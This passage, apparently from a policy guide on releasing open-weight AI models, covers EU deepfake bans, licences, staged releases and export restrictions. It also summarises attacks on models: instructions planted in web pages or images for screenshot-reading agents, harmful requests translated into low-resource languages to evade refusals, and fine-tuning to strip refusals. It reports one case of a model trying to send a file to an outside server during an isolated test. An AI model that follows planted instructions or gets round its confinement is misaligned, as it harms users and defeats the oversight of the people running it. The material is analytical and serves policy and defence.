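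Attackers can also use image input against the user. If a model relies on screenshots to carry out tasks for someone, an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or picture for it to follow. In one of Meta's tests, such attacks succeeded 28 per cent of the time against Muse Glimmer, 26 per cent against Gemma 4 and 40 per cent against Qwen3.6.

### Imitated voices

Many models that produce speech can imitate a person from a short recording, so a fraudster could phone an accounts department in the director's voice. Meta's safety framework covers fraud, so a developer that follows it would test for this. European law mostly relies on labelling. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect it. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems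 that reached the market from 2 August 2026 had to comply at once, and older ones by 2 December.

The Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't remove this duty. The duty applies to AI systems, meaning finished products, so it falls most clearly on a company that builds a voice service from open weights.

Marking generated speech does little against telephone fraud, because the victim has no detector and a fraudster who runs the weights privately can delete the step that adds the mark. Withholding one component of a model can do more. In July 2025 Kyutai, a French laboratory, published a speech model with a stock of ready-made voices but withheld the part that turns a new recording into a voice. Fraudsters can find other voice-cloning software, so this prevented only whatever fraud Kyutai's own release would have added.

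### Sexual images of real people

The AI Act now bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The Council and the European Parliament added these bans in 2026 to the European Commission's proposal of November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarises a Politico report, links the ban to the outcry after the chatbot Grok briefly made sexualised images of real people, including Sweden's deputy prime minister, on X.

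The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans a provider from marketing a system in two situations:

- The provider intends the system to make such material, as with "nudification" apps.
- The system foreseeably and repeatedly makes it without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and to correct misuse.

It also bans using any system for this purpose. But the Act doesn't count someone who uses AI for private, non-professional purposes as a "deployer", so a teenager who makes fake nudes at home falls under criminal law instead. EUobserver's *What is Europe doing about deepfake porn?* explains that EU countries have until June 2027 to criminalise creating and distributing such images, and mentions a Spanish case in which teenagers used free, downloadable software to make nude pictures of girls they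 knew. The American Take It Down Act, by contrast, requires the swift removal of such images, whichever model made them.

It is uncertain how the ban applies to published weights. The ban covers systems, and weights alone are a model. But the regulation's preamble mentions open-source releases, which suggests that lawmakers expected the ban to apply to some of them. Models and systems are also hard to separate in practice, since one command can download a model and start it with a chat window.

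It is harder to say what counts as significant technical modification. A developer could argue that fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals is significant. An authority could reply that this takes little time or money, and that users can often download a version someone else has altered. The person who published that version would probably be its provider, but may be anonymous. The developer's case is stronger if the original model cannot make explicit images, because a user would then have to train it to do so.

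The preamble lists measures that could count as safeguards, but only two of them, cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, are built into the weights.

The preamble says that when someone gets round a safeguard, the provider's corrections must be reasonable given how it distributed the system. This gives some protection to providers of open models, who cannot patch other people's copies. The duty to prevent misuse before release has no such allowance, so data cleaning is the most important safeguard for an open image generator.

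Breaches of the ban can cost up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That is more than twice the maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so a developer planning an image release could ask it to clarify how the ban applies to model weights.

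Enforcement has started slowly. UA.News cites a German think tank's finding that nine of the EU's ten most popular nudification sites were still available on the first day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the bans and that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU.

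Models that take in images but produce only text, such as Muse Glimmer, mostly avoid these bans because the bans concern images, video, audio and similar material.

### Meta's exclusion of the EU

Developers can also respond to European law by leaving the EU out of a release. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal Llama models from the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Its complaint was about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, not the AI Act. Meta had planned to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts and had sent EU users more than 2 billion notifications offering a chance to opt out. In June it was told to pause training on European data, and regulators then sent it dozens of questions.

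Data protection law only partly explains Meta's decision to withhold its multimodal model from the EU. Text posts are personal data too, yet Meta planned to release a larger text-only Llama there. It also planned to release the multimodal model in Britain, whose law is nearly identical, and said that British regulators interpreted the law faster. Meta may have been more cautious about photographs and video of people, and it may also have wanted to pressure European regulators.

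Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* denies rights in the multimodal models to people who live in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Hugging Face's pages for Llama 3.2 also blocked downloads in the EU, according to Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*.

The exclusion still allows some uses in the EU. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that a company based outside the EU may sell products containing these models to European customers, and may have staff in its EU offices work on them. Someone in Berlin who works directly for an American company may use the models for that job but not for a private project. A Berlin start-up may not build on them at all.

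Meta's 2026 release, Muse Glimmer, has no such exclusion. It uses Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without regional limits, and NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* page lists the deployment area as global. The training data include information from Meta's products and services, the type of data at issue in 2024. Meta began training on European users' public posts in 2025, which probably removed much of its reason for the exclusion. The old terms still apply to the old models, so as of August 2026 a company in Berlin could build on Muse Glimmer's image features but not on Llama 4's.

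### What recent open models take in and produce

Most general-purpose open models that handle images accept them as input but don't generate them. Developers tend to put speech and image generation into separate models. The table shows the main types of input, and several of the models that accept images also accept video as still frames.

| Model | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss (August 2025) | Text | Text |
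| Google's Gemma 4 31B (2026) | Text, images | Text |
| Meta's Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Text, images | Text |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Text, images | Text |
| Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | Text, images | Text |
| Mistral's Voxtral (July 2025) | Text, audio | Text |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni (September 2025) | Text, images, audio, video | Text, speech |
| Alibaba's Qwen-Image (August 2025) | Text | Images |

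OpenAI's stated reason for making gpt-oss text-only was as much commercial as technical. At launch, the company directed developers who needed multimodal features to its paid service. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a version for classifying content that is also text-only. Meta says image input lets Muse Glimmer interpret screenshots, charts and documents while carrying out tasks on a user's own computer.

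Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributes Meta's return to open weights to the rising cost of running AI and to businesses wanting more control. Those are good reasons to publish a model that reads invoices, but weaker reasons to publish one that imitates voices.

### Why models handle some languages better than others

A model learns a language mainly from text written in it, and a few languages supply most of the text online. Meta trained Llama 4 on 200 languages but supports only 12, up from eight in the previous generation. A language with a billion tokens, or about 10,000 books, would make up only one sixty-thousandth of Model C's training data. The model would also draw on what it had learned in other languages, which helps more with general facts than with grammar or local knowledge.

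Tokenisation, the step that splits text into tokens, adds to the gap. It uses a fixed list of tokens, which developers usually build from the most common letter combinations in their data. Muse Glimmer has 200,000 ordinary tokens for more than 100 languages. An equal split would give each language fewer than 2,000, but common languages get many more. A frequent English word usually has its own token, while a Burmese word may split into many small pieces. In the standard text encoding, each Burmese character takes three bytes of storage, compared with one for an English letter.

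A language that needs more tokens for the same content is more expensive to use. Muse Glimmer can process about 131,000 tokens at a time, so if a language needs three times as many tokens as English, the model can take in only a third as much content. The FLOP count for the same content also rises, because the formula is based on the number of tokens.

Developers often don't measure the resulting differences. Meta trained Muse Glimmer on more than 100 languages and warns that it has not evaluated all of them. Meta's main results cover 24 benchmarks, with no breakdown by language. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on an exam that people had translated into 14 languages. The larger model averaged about 81 per cent and scored lowest in Yoruba and Swahili. Translated exams can still miss errors that a native speaker would notice, because a model can choose the right answer in a language and still write awkward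 or wrong sentences in it.

Adding images creates more work for each language a model supports. Meta says Llama 4 supports 12 languages for text-to-text use, so the model may not read a chart in Thai as well as it reads a Thai paragraph. According to ConductAtlas, which records companies' terms, the model card also makes developers responsible for the risks of using other languages or more than five images at once.

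### Harmful requests in other languages

Refusals can be weaker outside English because developers do much of their safety training in English. In 2023, researchers at Brown University sent 520 harmful requests to GPT-4, both in English and in translation. It helped with under 1 per cent of the English requests, but with 79 per cent when the researchers could try each request in several languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scottish Gaelic. OpenAI has since replaced that model, so the figures don't describe current models, but they show how large the gap can become when nobody tests for it.

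In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore's AI safety institute, several countries tested two open-weight models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, as did the reliability of AI judges compared with human reviewers. A developer that uses AI judges instead of human reviewers to save money may therefore misjudge the languages in which its model is weakest.

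For open weights, gaps in refusals matter mainly to ordinary users and to companies that build products without adding filters, because a determined attacker can remove the refusals even in English.

Gaps in data filtering are more serious. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* began with a list of suspicious terms, and an English list would let a Russian virology paper through. A developer training a multilingual model would have to translate the list, check it with specialists and make sure the filter's second-stage model could read each language.

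### Who builds models for smaller languages

Governments want models that work in their own languages for public services, and they want to depend less on foreign companies. In September 2025, Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, trained on 15 trillion tokens from more than 1,000 languages. About 40 per cent of the data was not in English. Training the larger version, a dense model with 70 billion parameters, took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard formula, below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. India's government chose the start-up Sarvam AI in April 2025 to build a national model.

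Adapting an existing open model costs much less than training a new one. Singapore's SEA-LION project has built models for South-East Asian languages from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Meta allows developers to fine-tune Llama for languages it doesn't support. A large open release can therefore serve people whose languages its developer never tested, but whoever adapts it then has to do the safety testing.

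### What to publish of Model C

Suppose Model C's American developer trained it on more than 100 languages. The model takes in text, images, audio and video, and produces text, speech and images.

| Part of Model C | Extra testing | Can the developer hold it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Quality and refusals in each supported language | No, because they are part of the weights |
| Image and video input | Biology and hacking tasks with pictures, planted instructions | Yes, but outsiders could add a substitute |
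| Audio input | Spoken versions of harmful requests | Yes, but outsiders could add a substitute |
| Speech output | Voice imitation, marking, sexual audio | Yes |
| Image output | Sexual images of real people and children, marking | Yes |

Withholding the image encoder would give little protection. Someone could attach a public encoder, such as Muse Glimmer's, to Model C and train only the connection between them. Training on a billion tokens this way would take about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, or some 320 H100-hours. At the $2 an hour assumed for Model B, that is about $640, although the user would need some thirty chips to hold the model. The developer should therefore publish the encoder and test the model with pictures, because it must assume that users will add image input anyway.

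Speech and image output are better candidates for holding back. An outsider could connect Model C to a public image generator, but most of the harmful ability would come from the generator. The developer could offer image and voice features on its servers, where it can check consent. As with other server-only features, this would disadvantage researchers and users with confidential material.

Qwen-Image is already public, so withholding image output may do little to reduce risk, but the EU ban doesn't exempt a system because a similar one is available. If the developer publishes the image generator, it should remove sexual images from the training data and check whether brief fine-tuning restores the ability to generate them. It should get legal advice before running this check, because the regulation allows tests that involve child sexual abuse material only where national law provides a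 defence.

Testing 300 harmful requests in each of 30 languages, once in text and once with a picture, would produce 18,000 answers for people to review. At two minutes each, that would take 600 hours, and the reviewers must be fluent in the languages. Even if the model complied with none of the 300 requests in one set, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. The developer could start with the languages that most users will speak and add a few with little training data, where refusals are most likely to fail. If a Chinese company had trained Model C, it would also have to test minority-language translation for the draft export catalogue.

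The developer could also exclude the EU from the release, as Meta once did. A clear enough exclusion could avoid the systemic-risk duties that Model C's training compute would otherwise trigger. But Meta's exclusion might not be clear enough, because it let companies outside the EU sell products containing the models in Europe. Copies of the weights would reach Europe anyway, and blocking Europeans from the download page could weaken the claim that the weights are "published" under American export law.

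## Choosing the size, stages and licence of a release

Once a model has passed its tests, its developer has to decide how to release it. The developer can publish its best model or only a smaller one, either immediately or after a period of hosted access. It can also remove an ability before release or attach conditions to the licence. Until mid-2026, most large open models came out on the day their developers announced them, under licences with few conditions. Since July, Moonshot, Z.ai and Mistral have offered their largest models through their own servers first and have written their own licences.

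The table lists the main releases from August 2025 to early December 2026. Each date is the day the weights appeared, and the last column shows how many days customers had already been able to use the model on the developer's servers.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Total parameters (active) | Licence | Days hosted first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 5 August 2025 | 117 billion (5.1 billion) | Apache 2.0 | 0 |
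| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 6 November 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | MIT with one condition | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 2 December 2025 | 675 billion (41 billion) | Apache 2.0 | 0 |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | February 2026 | 744 billion (40 billion) | MIT | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 24 April 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | MIT | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 27 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Moonshot's own | 11 |
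| Muse Glimmer | Meta | 10 August 2026 | 30 billion | Apache 2.0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Late August 2026 | 744 billion (40 billion) | Z.ai's own | About 14 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | September 2026 | About 1 trillion | Unconfirmed | 0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 29 October 2026 | 1.05 trillion (52 billion) | Mistral's own | 23 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 4 November 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Moonshot's own | 12 |
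| GLM-5.4 | Z.ai | Not yet published | About 750 billion | Not announced | Hosted since 23 November |

Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October, promised the weights by the end of the month and published them two days early, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI promised that model's weights by 27 July, and Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reports that they came out that day. Z.ai says it will publish the weights of GLM-5.4 once it has completed its safety measures, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026), but it has given no date.

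### Who can run a trillion-parameter model

A model's total parameter count, not its active one, sets the memory it needs:

**Memory for the weights in bytes = total parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8**

Developers usually publish large models at 8 or 4 bits per parameter. Going from 8 bits to 4 halves the memory the weights need and usually reduces accuracy slightly. A running model also needs memory for the text it is processing, so the chip counts below allow a fifth more memory than the weights need. The counts are for H100s with 80 gigabytes each, at an assumed $2 an hour.

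| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 8 bits | 120 GB | 1,000 GB | 2,400 GB |
| Weights at 4 bits | 60 GB | 500 GB | 1,200 GB |
| H100s at 8 bits | 2 | 15 | 36 |
| H100s at 4 bits | 1 | 8 | 18 |
| Monthly rent at 4 bits | $1,440 | $11,520 | $25,920 |

A small company can therefore afford to run Model B, which fits on one ordinary eight-chip server at 4 bits. The formula fits real models well. At 4 bits, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters should take 1.4 terabytes, which is the file size Forkast reports. With the same allowance, Kimi K3 needs 21 H100s.

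Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for K3, because a large group of closely linked chips serves the model more efficiently. At $2 an hour each, 64 chips cost about $92,000 a month. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, which has the same number of parameters as K3, so the same money would buy about 9 billion output tokens from Moonshot. Most companies generate far fewer, and those that run their own copy probably do so for privacy or control.

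A single user who can accept slow output needs much less. The idle parameters can sit in a server's ordinary memory, which is far cheaper than memory on the chips. For one conversation, the computer reads only the active parameters for each token, about 25 gigabytes for Model B at 4 bits. Memory that delivers 400 gigabytes a second would allow at most 16 tokens a second for Model B, or 8 for Model C. That is fast enough for one person, including someone who intends harm, but too slow for a business with thousands of customers, whose combined requests need nearly all the experts at once.

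A developer can also increase a model's computation without increasing its memory. GLM-5.4, for example, runs 28 of its layers twice, according to Mynavi News. The short FLOP formula would understate the computation for such a model because it counts each active parameter only once per token.

### Publishing the flagship or a smaller model

The customers who most want weights often also want the best model. For example, Revolut, a British financial company, had 2,000 engineers programming with GLM-5.3 on its own servers, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*. If Z.ai kept its next flagship closed, Revolut would have to choose between using an ageing model and sending its code to Z.ai.

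Outsiders can also examine a published model more freely. In October the Canadian company Cohere said that Alibaba's open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

A developer can publish the weights of its flagship model without having to sell access to it cheaply. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot did not price Kimi K3 as a discount substitute for the leading closed models. It charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. It probably helped that few customers could run so large a model themselves. Three months later, Moonshot cut both prices by a third for K3.1 Pro, a sign that competitors were catching up.

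Alibaba took the opposite course on 16 November, when it launched Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and kept its weights closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships. On 4 December it published Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose name indicates 35 billion parameters with 3 billion active. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as a model for people's own computers. At 4 bits its weights take 17.5 gigabytes, so it fits on a good home graphics card.

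Z.ai has combined the two approaches by publishing a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on the first day and delaying the flagship. The Flash model is still large, with 320 billion parameters according to The Geek's *Китайская Z.ai открыла веса мощной ИИ-модели GLM-5.3*.

A smaller model can perform closer to larger ones than its size suggests. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports on an open model with 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. The model came first on two tests and second on eight more in a comparison with four open models of 428 billion to 975 billion parameters. The developers ran the comparison themselves, so it needs independent checking. If the results hold, users lose less when a developer withholds its largest model and releases a smaller one, but the public also gains less protection.

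### Why companies open or close their models

Alibaba earns money from cloud computing, so it can profit from people who use Qwen for free, since some rent its servers and many get used to its tools. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* calls Qwen the most downloaded family of open models in the world. But if Alibaba opens its best model, rival clouds can sell it too. Alibaba sells its closed flagship, Qwen4-Max, through its own cloud and apps. Keeping it closed gives customers a reason to use those services, along with the AI chips Alibaba is building and the 20 gigawatts of data centres it plans by 2032.

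OpenAI sells access to its models, so an open model as good as its paid ones would draw customers away from them. It limited that risk by making gpt-oss text-only and weaker than its closed models. The release still helped it compete for customers who can't send their data to an outside server and would otherwise have built on Qwen or DeepSeek.

Meta sells advertising, and cheap AI lowers its costs no matter who makes it. For years, Meta could therefore give away its largest Llama models without losing sales. It now sells access to its closed Muse Spark models, so it has more to lose by releasing their weights. Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, competes little with that business.

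Nvidia has the simplest reasons for openness, since most companies that run open models need its chips. With closed models, a few large developers buy most of the chips and can bargain or design their own. But openness also helps Nvidia's competitors. By the day after Moonshot published K3's weights, Alibaba's cloud unit said the model worked with its Zhenwu chips, and a computing platform built on Huawei's Ascend chips had also adapted it, according to Feng. Nvidia also risks annoying its biggest customers if its own open models compete with theirs.

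Z.ai says it delays releasing weights for safety reasons, but Xataka suspects a commercial motive, because people who want the newest GLM have to pay for a subscription until the weights are released. Both explanations could be true. Outsiders can judge better by looking at what the company does during the delay.

### What a delay is for

During a hosted period, the developer can still correct or withdraw the model, and others can test it. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026 that Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai claims to have found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. The count has not been independently confirmed. Still, a downloaded copy of the model can't exploit flaws that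 have already been repaired, so this benefit lasts after the weights are released.

Two weeks is a short time for such repairs, since large organisations often take months to install them.

Moonshot gave a more technical reason for waiting 11 days to publish K3's weights. It was working with hosting companies and open-source programmers so that the model would run properly everywhere. AISI and CAISI ran their hacking tests during that time. Moonshot published the weights four days after they reported, as it had promised before the tests began. The public learned something useful from the tests, but the results seem to have had no effect on the release.

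Mistral's 23 days raise a different problem. According to menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4*, Mistral says it improved the model after the preview, notably at programming and defensive security, before publishing the weights. Anyone who tested the preview therefore tested a slightly different model from the one released.

Z.ai has released GLM-5.4 in more steps. Subscribers got it on 23 November. Z.ai opened the API on 2 December, as ITHome's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* reports. The same day, Multiverse Computing (2026), a Spanish company that compresses AI models, announced that it would get early access to new GLM models to prepare its own versions. Z.ai has not yet released the weights publicly. Xataka adds that Chinese researchers have proposed that developers of all open models routinely do security work before publication.

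### Removing abilities first

Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their newest models' offensive hacking abilities while improving their defensive ones. Tencent did so with Hy4, which it released in November. For Qwen4-Max, Alibaba kept training data on finding and fixing flaws but removed data meant to improve attack skills, according to Stan.

Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data and reinforcement learning of K3.1 Pro because it didn't want to push an open-weight model to the limit of offensive ability, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). Moonshot reported that the released version solved 81 per cent of the problems on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a version without the restrictions solved 90.5 per cent.

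The reduction is small, as the published model still solves about nine problems for every ten that the unrestricted one solves. The result also fits the doubt about filtering in the *Deep Ignorance* study, since hacking draws on the programming skills that Moonshot worked to improve. Z.ai had the same difficulty with GLM-5.3, which it trained mainly for long programming tasks. The model's score on a test of software flaws unexpectedly rose from 77.2 to 84.5 per cent, according to The Geek.

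Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing such material balances cost and effect well but can't eliminate the risk. Removal makes most sense for a developer that has already decided to publish, because a modest obstacle is better than none.

Ding and Anderson link these changes to China's draft export catalogue, which would ban exports of certain attack tools. The timing only partly supports this. MOFCOM published the draft on 16 October and Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro a week later, too soon to have retrained a model of that size. Moonshot must have decided earlier, perhaps because the ministries had already consulted companies, or because K3's hacking tests had drawn attention in July. Z.ai's reviews also came two months before the draft.

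Mistral instead trained Large 4 to refuse malicious hacking requests. It claims a refusal rate of 96.6 per cent, the highest it measured among open models, but concedes that the model could make real attacks easier. As with gpt-oss, the refusal rate is weak evidence of how an altered copy will behave. Mistral gives a specialised version to selected partners, such as Orange Cyberdefense.

### What a licence can enforce

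Standard licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone use, change and sell the model. Mistral has changed its approach to licensing twice. In July 2024 it published Mistral Large 2 for research and non-commercial use only (Willison, *Mistral Large 2*). In December 2025 it announced Large 3 under Apache 2.0 (Mistral AI, *Mistral 3*). Companies may use and adapt Large 4 freely but need a separate agreement to sell access to it as a service.

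Moonshot has moved in the same direction more gradually. It first required commercial users with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* suggests that this clause reflects worry about American companies using Chinese models without saying so. K3's licence added a requirement that companies negotiate with Moonshot if they sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million a year. Internal use and customer-service chatbots remain free, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

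Hosting clauses solve a commercial problem for developers, which is that a cloud company that paid nothing for the training can offer the same model more cheaply than they can. The clauses are also fairly easy to enforce, since a hosting company has to advertise what it sells.

Z.ai uses its licence partly for safety. According to Xataka, hosting companies with revenue above $10 billion must pass a Z.ai security review before they offer GLM-5.3. Focusing on hosts makes sense because they can still log requests and ban users after the weights are public. But the threshold covers only the largest cloud companies, which already have security teams. It exempts small hosts with no monitoring, which are a better choice for criminals.

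In Europe, a developer that requires separate agreements loses the AI Act's open-source exemption. This could matter for GLM-5.3. Its base model, GLM-5, has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to *GLM-5 Launch Signals a New Era in AI* (2026). That comes to 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold unless later training added half as much again. Mistral Large 4 would pass the threshold after training on about 32 trillion tokens, and news.at found nothing in Mistral's documents about how the company classifies the model.

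### How a release plan fails

Weights can leak before the planned release date. In February 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted a copy for anyone to download. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a compressed Mistral model under another name. People noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral's hosted service, and the company confirmed that an early customer's employee had leaked it. The usual sign of a leak is an unfamiliar model that performs suspiciously well and writes like a closed one. A hidden mark in each partner's copy helps identify the source of a leak, but the developer can't get the file back, so it should finish its worst-case tests before any partner receives the weights.

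Outsiders often spot undisclosed use of a model before its developer acts on it. In March 2026 a programmer found an identifier for Kimi K2.5 in the traffic of a new coding model from the American company Cursor, which hadn't mentioned Kimi at launch. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, said that Cursor had permission through a hosting partner, so it was not a breach. Criminals who misuse a model in private leave no such traces, so a licence that bans hacking mostly gives the developer grounds to act against people it can already identify.

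An attacker could train K3.1 Pro on a billion tokens in about 500 H100-hours, or $1,000 at the same rent, but would need a cluster big enough to hold the model and, above all, good training material. The developer can check for restored abilities by running its own test on the most popular altered copies every month. If an altered K3.1 Pro solves nearly 90 per cent of the problems in Moonshot's test, most of the effect of removing the data has gone. The developer can't withdraw the model, but it can warn defenders and decide more carefully about the next model.

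Delaying the release of a model's weights achieves little if nobody tests the model in the meantime. The warning signs are a publication date fixed before testing began, no named outside tester, and weights that differ from the hosted version. The delay also has to be long enough for the tests. SecureBio needed 18 days for its work on a closed OpenAI model, which is longer than Moonshot hosted either K3 or K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. A developer can make a delay more credible by saying in advance which results would extend it.

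### Models A, B and C

Suppose American developers made all three models and the worst-case tests found nothing above a threshold. Model A runs on one chip, many similar models exist, and its developer can let testers use it privately. A public hosted period would add little, so the developer can publish the weights on the first day. Apache 2.0 is the best licence for Model A, because a hosting clause would lose the EU exemption and bring little benefit when almost anyone can host the model.

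Model B has already lost the exemption because of its training compute, so a hosting clause would not add to its developer's obligations under the AI Act. As B needs a full server, many customers will pay someone to run it, and the clause affects who can earn that money. The developer should host the model for at least a month while outsiders test it, and should then publish exactly the version they tested. If the tests show a dangerous hacking ability, the developer could keep B closed and publish a smaller model that lacks that ability. A Chinese developer might want a shorter hosted period, since the ranking test in the draft export catalogue gives it a reason to publish before anyone has ranked the model.

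Model C's developer would benefit most from a longer wait, perhaps two or three months, because fewer comparable models are public and defenders would have more time to fix the flaws the model finds. The developer could publish the version that takes in text, images, audio and video and keep the speech and image generators on its own servers. Most users will rent the 18 chips or buy access from a host, so the licence could require every host, whatever its revenue, to keep logs and act on reports of misuse. Someone who owns a server with enough memory can still run the model without these safeguards.

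## Judging whether a restriction on open releases would lower the risk

A developer that has tested its model and chosen a licence may still find a government in the way. In July 2026, American officials threatened Moonshot with sanctions within a week of its announcing Kimi K3. But a restriction can be legal and strict and still leave the danger where it was. Before adopting one, a regulator should be able to answer four questions:

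- Which harm should the rule prevent?
- Who would cause that harm, and would the rule stop them?
- What could they use instead, and how soon?
- What would defenders and other users lose?

People often don't specify which harm a restriction is meant to prevent. The American debate mixes at least four: criminals or terrorists using a model for attacks, the Chinese state gaining stronger AI, Chinese companies copying American models, and American companies coming to depend on Chinese models. A rule that forbids American companies to use Kimi K3 might reduce their dependence on China, but it would hardly affect a ransomware gang.

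### How long a restriction in one country lasts

A rule in one country doesn't bind developers elsewhere. If a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model, anyone the rule was meant to stop can download that one:

**Time bought = date a comparable open model appears − date the restricted model would have appeared**

In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier, depending on the measure (Uren 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Lawfare). Suppose an American developer plans to publish Model C's weights on 1 January 2027. Tests find the model as good at hacking as the best closed models of 1 October 2026, and the US government stops the release. By AISI's estimate, a foreign open model would match Model C between 1 February and 1 May 2027.

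| Assumption | Comparable open model appears | Time bought |
|---|---|---|
| One is already public | Before 1 January 2027 | None |
| Open models trail by 4 months | 1 February 2027 | 1 month |
| Open models trail by 7 months | 1 May 2027 | 4 months |
| They trail by 7 months and lose another 6 to chip controls | 1 November 2027 | 10 months |

The last row is based on Moonshot's reported fear that losing overseas computing would lengthen its release cycle from six months to twelve. It is generous, because it assumes that every other foreign developer would lose as much time. The four-month row may be generous too, because AISI measured Chinese models released in mid-April, and Uren thinks Kimi K3 was a significant advance on them.

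A longer delay is better only if the restriction prevents more harm each month than it causes. Suppose misuse of Model C would do $30 million of damage a month, and withholding it would cost honest users $10 million a month. Both effects end when the substitute arrives, so the restriction has a net benefit of $20 million if that takes one month and $80 million if it takes four. If the figures were reversed, the restriction would do $20 million of net harm over one month and $80 million over four.

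Attackers who turn to a substitute model can't exploit flaws that software makers repaired during the delay. A regulator that restricts a release without giving defenders access to the model wastes most of that delay.

### What Washington threatened after Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Four days later, Axios reported that the model had revived efforts inside the US administration to impose de facto bans on foreign open models, according to *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Chinese experts told the newspaper that such restrictions would expose American weaknesses without stopping China's progress.

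On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale and of using export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were possible. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds*, an article from the International Center for Law & Economics, points out that the alleged conduct involved fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips, not open weights. The accusations are contested. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House, according to Stan (2026), in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*. Dean Ball of OpenAI, a Moonshot competitor, doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance.

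Reports followed that some officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open models. Limits on government purchases had already been proposed in the No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2025 that would bar federal agencies from buying AI made in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

| Measure | Whom it directly restricts | Effect on someone planning an attack |
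|---|---|---|
| Entity List | American suppliers to the developer | None, since downloads continue |
| Sanctions | People who pay or contract with the developer | Little, since the weights are free |
| Ban on business use | Law-abiding American companies | Almost none |
| Limits on government purchases | Federal agencies | None |
| Ban on hosting | Download sites and cloud companies | Some, mainly for people with little skill or hardware |

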